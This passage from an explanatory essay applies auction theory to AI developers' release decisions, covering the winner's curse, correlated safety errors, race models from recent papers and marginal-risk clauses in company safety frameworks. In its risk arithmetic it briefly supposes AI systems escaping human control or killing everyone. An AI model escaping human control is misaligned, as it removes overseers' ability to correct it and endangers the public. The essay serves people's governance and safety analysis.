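The government can lease a tract to only one winner, but several developers can release similar systems. The threshold of 0.54 assumes that the first release does all the good or harm, so a developer's choice matters only if its rival holds back. If a second release added a quarter as much good or harm as the first, the best threshold for two altruistic developers would be 0.36. If it added as much as the first, the threshold would be zero, because each developer's choice would have the same effect whatever the other did. A developer should still lower its estimate if it learned that its rival had held back, but it would no longer have reason to assume in advance that its rival had done so.

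### Misjudgment or material incentives

Developers might release too much because they overestimate how safe their systems are, or because they gain from releasing despite the danger. The winner's curse explains only the first reason. Users of the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, argued about this in May 2025 under the essay *What if we just…didn't build AGI?* (Sharpe, 2025). The essay blames a coordination problem, in which everyone might privately think the race is madness but nobody wants to urge caution while others push ahead.

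Matthew Barnett replied that the cause is "epistemic, not game-theoretic": developers choose different speeds because they disagree about how dangerous AI is and how much growth is worth. He argued that each developer's private calculation already includes much of what matters to society, because extinction would kill the engineers and investors too, while higher incomes and earlier medical breakthroughs would benefit people far beyond the winning company.

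One argument was that developers compare releasing with a world in which their rivals release, so they count only the risk they add, and that a small lead can make the difference between large profits and bankruptcy. Barnett accepted that competition makes companies take more risk, but doubted that it makes them move much faster than would be best for society. As a test, he suggested that companies that really wanted collective restraint would lobby for everyone to slow down while racing in the meantime, and he knew of none that did.

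By that test, Amodei's later call for common limits on the pace of AI progress is evidence that incentives matter, though the evidence is weak because a public appeal requires little of the person making it.

Misjudgment and incentives can also worsen each other. The least worried developer raises the risk everyone faces, and the others then take that higher risk as the baseline for their own decisions.

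### Correlated estimates and correlated outcomes

The error correlation ρ measures whether developers make the same mistakes about safety, not whether one developer's system is likely to be dangerous if another's is. A pure common-value auction doesn't need this distinction, because all the bidders are estimating the value of the same object. But two AI developers could adapt the same open model and test it by unrelated methods, which would give them similar systems and mostly independent errors. Two others could build very different systems and make similar errors because they rely on the same flawed benchmark.

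Suppose two AI systems each have a 5 percent chance of causing a disaster, and let r be the correlation in their actual safety. The chance of at least one disaster is 9.75 percent at r = 0 and 5 percent at r = 1. The average number of disasters is the same in both cases, but at r = 1 they always come in pairs.

When ρ is high, a second developer's approval adds little to the first's, but the outcome of one release is still good evidence about the next if r is high. Developers with similar systems and shared errors would therefore learn little from each other's opinions before a release and a lot from the results afterwards.

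### A race between firms that agree about the danger

Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, model a race between two equally optimistic firms. Each firm has a system that is unsafe with probability λ, and can release it in period 1 or wait until period 2. A safe system earns 1 in each period if the firm has the market to itself. An unsafe system causes a disaster as soon as it is released, and the firm pays L in liability and then withdraws it. Firms that release together split the profits and the liability.

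A firm that waits can run a private beta test in period 1, which detects an unsafe system with probability β and never flags a safe one. But waiting can mean a smaller market share. If only one firm releases early and its system is safe, it keeps a share k of the market, more than half, when the other joins in period 2.

Choi and colleagues concentrate on cases where an early release loses money in period 1 on average, so that

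E_s = (1 – λ) – λL

is negative. Suppose the beta test is perfect. An early release then reveals nothing that the test wouldn't, and the firms would earn the most between them if both waited. But a firm that releases early can expect a larger market share later, which is worth

E_p = δ · (1 – λ)(1 – λ + rλ) · (k – ½).

Here δ is the weight on period 2, and (1 – λ)(1 – λ + rλ) is the chance that both systems are safe. If E_p is larger than the loss |E_s|, each firm releases early whatever the other does. If E_p is between half the loss and the whole loss, each firm wants to release early only if the other does, because they would then split the loss. Choi and colleagues attribute early releases in that case to a "fear of missing out". If E_p is less than half the loss, both firms wait.

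Suppose λ = 0.56, L and δ are both 1, and k = 0.8. The expected loss is then 0.12.

| Correlation of safety, r | Chance that both systems are safe | Later gain from releasing early, E_p | What the firms do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19% | 0.058 | both wait |
| 0.5 | 32% | 0.095 | both wait, or both release early |
| 1 | 44% | 0.132 | both release early |

Similar technology makes the race worse because a head start pays off only if the rival later has a safe system to sell. At r = 1, each firm earns 0.16 on average by releasing early but would earn 0.22 if both waited. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom.

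The firms agree about the danger and still do worse than they could, so a coordination problem can arise even when no one misjudges the risk. But Barnett's argument holds if developers bear enough of the harm themselves. If L were 2 in this example, both firms would wait at every value of r.

### Waiting for a rival to go first

Similar technology can also make firms wait for each other. If r = 1, each firm can learn from the other's release whether its own system is safe, which is valuable when the beta test is unreliable. Suppose the test catches 70 percent of unsafe systems, λ is 0.62 and k is 0.6, with L and δ still 1. If only one firm released early, it would lose 0.012 on average and the other would make 0.152. So neither goes first, and together they earn 0.064, compared with the 0.14 they would have earned if either or both had released early.

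Choi and colleagues find that when L and δ are both 1, the main problem changes from a race to the bottom to excessive waiting as λ rises from one-half. When λ is above about 0.73, neither firm would release early even if the two coordinated. For these values of L and δ, more similar technology makes a race to the bottom more likely where that is the main problem, and usually makes excessive waiting more likely where waiting is the main problem.

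"Too few" refers to the firms' joint profits. If a disaster would do enough harm to society and the two periods count equally, everyone is best off when both firms wait, whatever their reasons.

In the model, a firm can easily learn from a rival's release because an unsafe system always causes a disaster in the period it is released. If it did so only 20 percent of the time, a system with a 50 percent chance of being unsafe would still have a 44 percent chance of being unsafe after an uneventful first period, so a firm that waited would learn little. Choi and colleagues also assume that a firm can withdraw a bad system without further damage, and note that an early release otherwise loses its value as an experiment.

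Standard auction models leave out harm to losers, so they treat a firm that waits as unharmed by its rival's disaster. Including that harm could strengthen the incentive to race. A firm that would suffer from the disaster anyway has less to lose by releasing as well, at least if a second disaster would add little to the harm from the first.

They propose making firms liable for enough of the damage and reducing both the first-mover advantage and the similarity between systems. For a single firm, the right liability is L = D/(1 + C), where D is the total harm to society, C is consumers' benefit from a safe system, and the firm's own profit is set to 1. They think direct regulation may also be needed, because fear of missing out greatly widens the range of conditions in which firms release too early.

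### Judging risk against competitors' systems

Under some safety policies, a competitor's release can affect how much protection a company requires for its own systems. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler et al., 2025), a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI, examined the thirteen organisations that had published safety frameworks by October 2025. At least six (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) considered marginal risk relative to competitors, meaning the risk a system adds to what others have already released.

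The policies' wording varied. Anthropic's policy at the time said that if another developer passed a dangerous capability level without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own, because it would be adding only a small amount of risk. If it did, it would also acknowledge the overall risk and urge the US government to act. OpenAI's policy required it to confirm the situation rigorously, judge that any change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change, and stay more protective than the other developer. Amazon's and Microsoft's policies were less explicit and compared the companies' models with tools already available.

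A reasonable argument for these clauses is that strict safeguards on one company's model cost money and may prevent very little harm if a terrorist can already get the same help from another model. But the clauses can also spread one developer's mistake to the others.

In the earlier example of five developers with independent errors, at least one released the harmful system 58 percent of the time, and 0.8 developers released it on average. Now suppose that whenever one developer releases it, the other four follow because the danger is already out in the world. The chance of at least one release is still 58 percent, but the average number of releases rises to 2.9. The developers' decisions are now perfectly correlated, even though their errors are still independent and four of them may still believe that the system is harmful.

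A developer can also misjudge its competitors. Williams and colleagues point out that it has to establish how capable a rival's model is, how good that model's safeguards are, and whether weakening its own safeguards would raise the total risk. It may overestimate the rival's abilities because of a press release, or know nothing about safeguards the rival keeps secret.

A company that compares itself with whichever competitor seems least careful faces a small winner's curse. It will tend to underestimate that competitor's safeguards and so set its own standard too low, even if its estimates are unbiased. Suppose five competitors have equally good safeguards, and the company estimates the strength of each with an independent error of standard deviation σ. On average, the competitor that looks weakest will look 1.16σ weaker than it is.

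Even with perfect information, the total risk stays the same only under certain conditions. For misuse, Williams and colleagues list three: bad actors must know about the riskier model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using two models together. They consider the last one unlikely. Accidents such as bad medical advice increase with the number of users. If two systems each have a 1 percent chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one escapes could be nearly 2 percent.

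*marginal risk is bs*, an online essay, objects that there are only three to ten frontier developers, so one developer's share of the risk can't be very small. This is about right when each developer's risk is low and independent of the others'. If three developers each have a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster, the total risk is about 3 percent, and each developer adds about 1 percentage point.

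The auction model can fail when the danger is very high. Suppose each of three developers has an independent 80 percent chance of building a system that could kill everyone, and the first such system decides the outcome and has a 10 percent chance of being safe. The risk of extinction is 72 percent with one developer, 86 percent with two and 89 percent with three. Each of the three adds less than 3 percentage points if the other two continue, but the entire risk would be removed if all three stopped.

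Small increases can also accumulate. If each new model is allowed to be 10 percent riskier than the riskiest one already available, the tenth could be about 2.6 times as risky as the original model. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the developer it was responding to would prevent this if every company made the same promise and judged its competitors correctly. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that developers are inconsistent about whether they compare a new model with a world without modern AI or with the most dangerous models already available. Comparing every model with a world without modern AI would make the accumulation visible.

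### The first to decide

In a sealed-bid auction, bidders all decide at the same time, but developers can keep testing until they are confident. *Impact of correlated information on pioneering decisions* (Stickler, Ott and colleagues, 2023) models people who gather evidence about a yes-or-no question and decide once it is strong enough. At each step, everyone sees the same observation with probability c, and otherwise each person sees a separate one. Nobody knows which observations are shared or whether anyone else has decided.

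Although all the deciders require equally strong evidence, the first to decide is less accurate than someone deciding alone if the group shares some but not all of its observations. The effect is largest when about half are shared. If none or all are shared, the first to decide is as reliable as the rest. In large groups, early deciders can be less accurate than late ones by as much as 20 percent.

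Shared evidence pushes everyone the same way. Other people's private observations tend to contradict it when it is misleading, which delays their decisions, and to agree with it when it is correct, which speeds them up. Someone who decides well before the others is therefore more likely to have followed misleading shared evidence. In a simple version, two people each wait until one answer is ahead by two observations, and each observation is right 73 percent of the time. A person deciding alone is right 88.1 percent of the time, but at c = 0.5 the first of the two to decide is right only 86.2 percent of the time.

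This problem differs from the winner's curse, which is worst when errors are independent. In the model, the first decision counts whether it is yes or no, while the winner's curse comes from selecting the most optimistic estimate. Developers could face both problems, since the public sees who releases first but often doesn't see who first decided against releasing. If developers shared half their evidence, the winner's curse would weaken, but speed would become a less reliable sign.

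A majority vote among the first fifth of the deciders helped only a little, because these early deciders tended to share the same misleading evidence. Stickler and colleagues note that if decisions were public, the first person ready to decide could infer from the others' silence that some of their evidence pointed the other way. A developer about to release a system could reason similarly, but only if it knew that the others had systems to release.

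### Rivals who may not exist

In most auction models, bidders know how many rivals they have. *Bidding in Common-Value Auctions with an Unknown Number of Competitors* (Lauermann and Speit, 2023) studies first-price auctions in which the number of bidders is random and unknown to them, and the object's value is either high or low. A bidder who wins with a low bid may have won because everyone else was even more pessimistic, or because there were no other bidders, which is no evidence that the value is low.

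In their example, the object is worth 1 or 0 with equal probability. Suppose that higher signals lead to higher bids and that a bidder expects five rivals on average. The following averages ignore the information in her own signal. Winning with the lowest possible signal implies an average value of 0.50, because she must have had no rivals. Winning with a middling signal implies 0.35. Winning with the highest possible signal implies 0.50 again, because she would have won whatever signals her rivals had.

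Winning with a low bid can therefore be better news than winning with a somewhat higher one, which Lauermann and Speit call a "winner's blessing". This also disrupts the usual equilibrium, in which bidders with higher signals bid more. When bidders expect enough rivals, those with low signals instead bunch together on two neighbouring bids.

The same uncertainty affects what a developer should infer from being the only one to release. In the earlier example of five developers whose signals were each right 75 percent of the time, one favourable signal against four unfavourable ones left only a 1 in 28 chance that the release was good. Suppose there is an even chance that nobody else has a comparable system, and that if the others have one, they hold back only when their signals are unfavourable. If the developer with the favourable signal sees no other releases, the chance that its release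 is good is 70 percent.

A developer can greatly overcorrect if it mistakes a lack of rivals for a lack of confidence among rivals. Frontier developers are few and well known, but they keep many details of their unreleased systems secret, so a developer could realistically be unsure how many rivals it faces. Lauermann and Speit assume that signals are independent given the value, so their results do not cover errors that developers share.

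### When it helps to know how capable rivals are

Publishing developers' capabilities would remove some of this uncertainty, but it could also intensify the race. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) model competitors who can improve their chance of winning by spending less on safety. When capabilities become public in the model, competitors who discover that they are far apart compete less, while those who discover that they are close spend even less on safety.

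Whether public knowledge makes a race safer or more dangerous depends on how decisive the race is, meaning how much a small lead improves the chance of winning. Public knowledge makes highly decisive races more dangerous, because close rivals then gain a lot by sacrificing a little safety. It usually makes less decisive races safer. An earlier model found public knowledge more dangerous, but it assumed that the slightest lead guaranteed victory.

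Emery-Xu and colleagues also find that races are more dangerous when the losers' systems contribute more of the total risk. Losers tend to be the less capable competitors, who cut more corners to catch up, and each competitor has less reason to work on safety if the outcome also depends on everyone else's efforts. But in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a laggard doesn't use a risky technology until it catches up if the rivalry is only moderate or the laggard is not very capable.

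These models concern knowledge of rivals' strength, while the government's published estimate in the oil auction concerned the tract's value. A report on how dangerous a kind of system is can correct everyone's estimate of V without showing who is ahead. Many AI evaluations measure capability and danger together, so publishing their results both corrects estimates of V and shows who is ahead.
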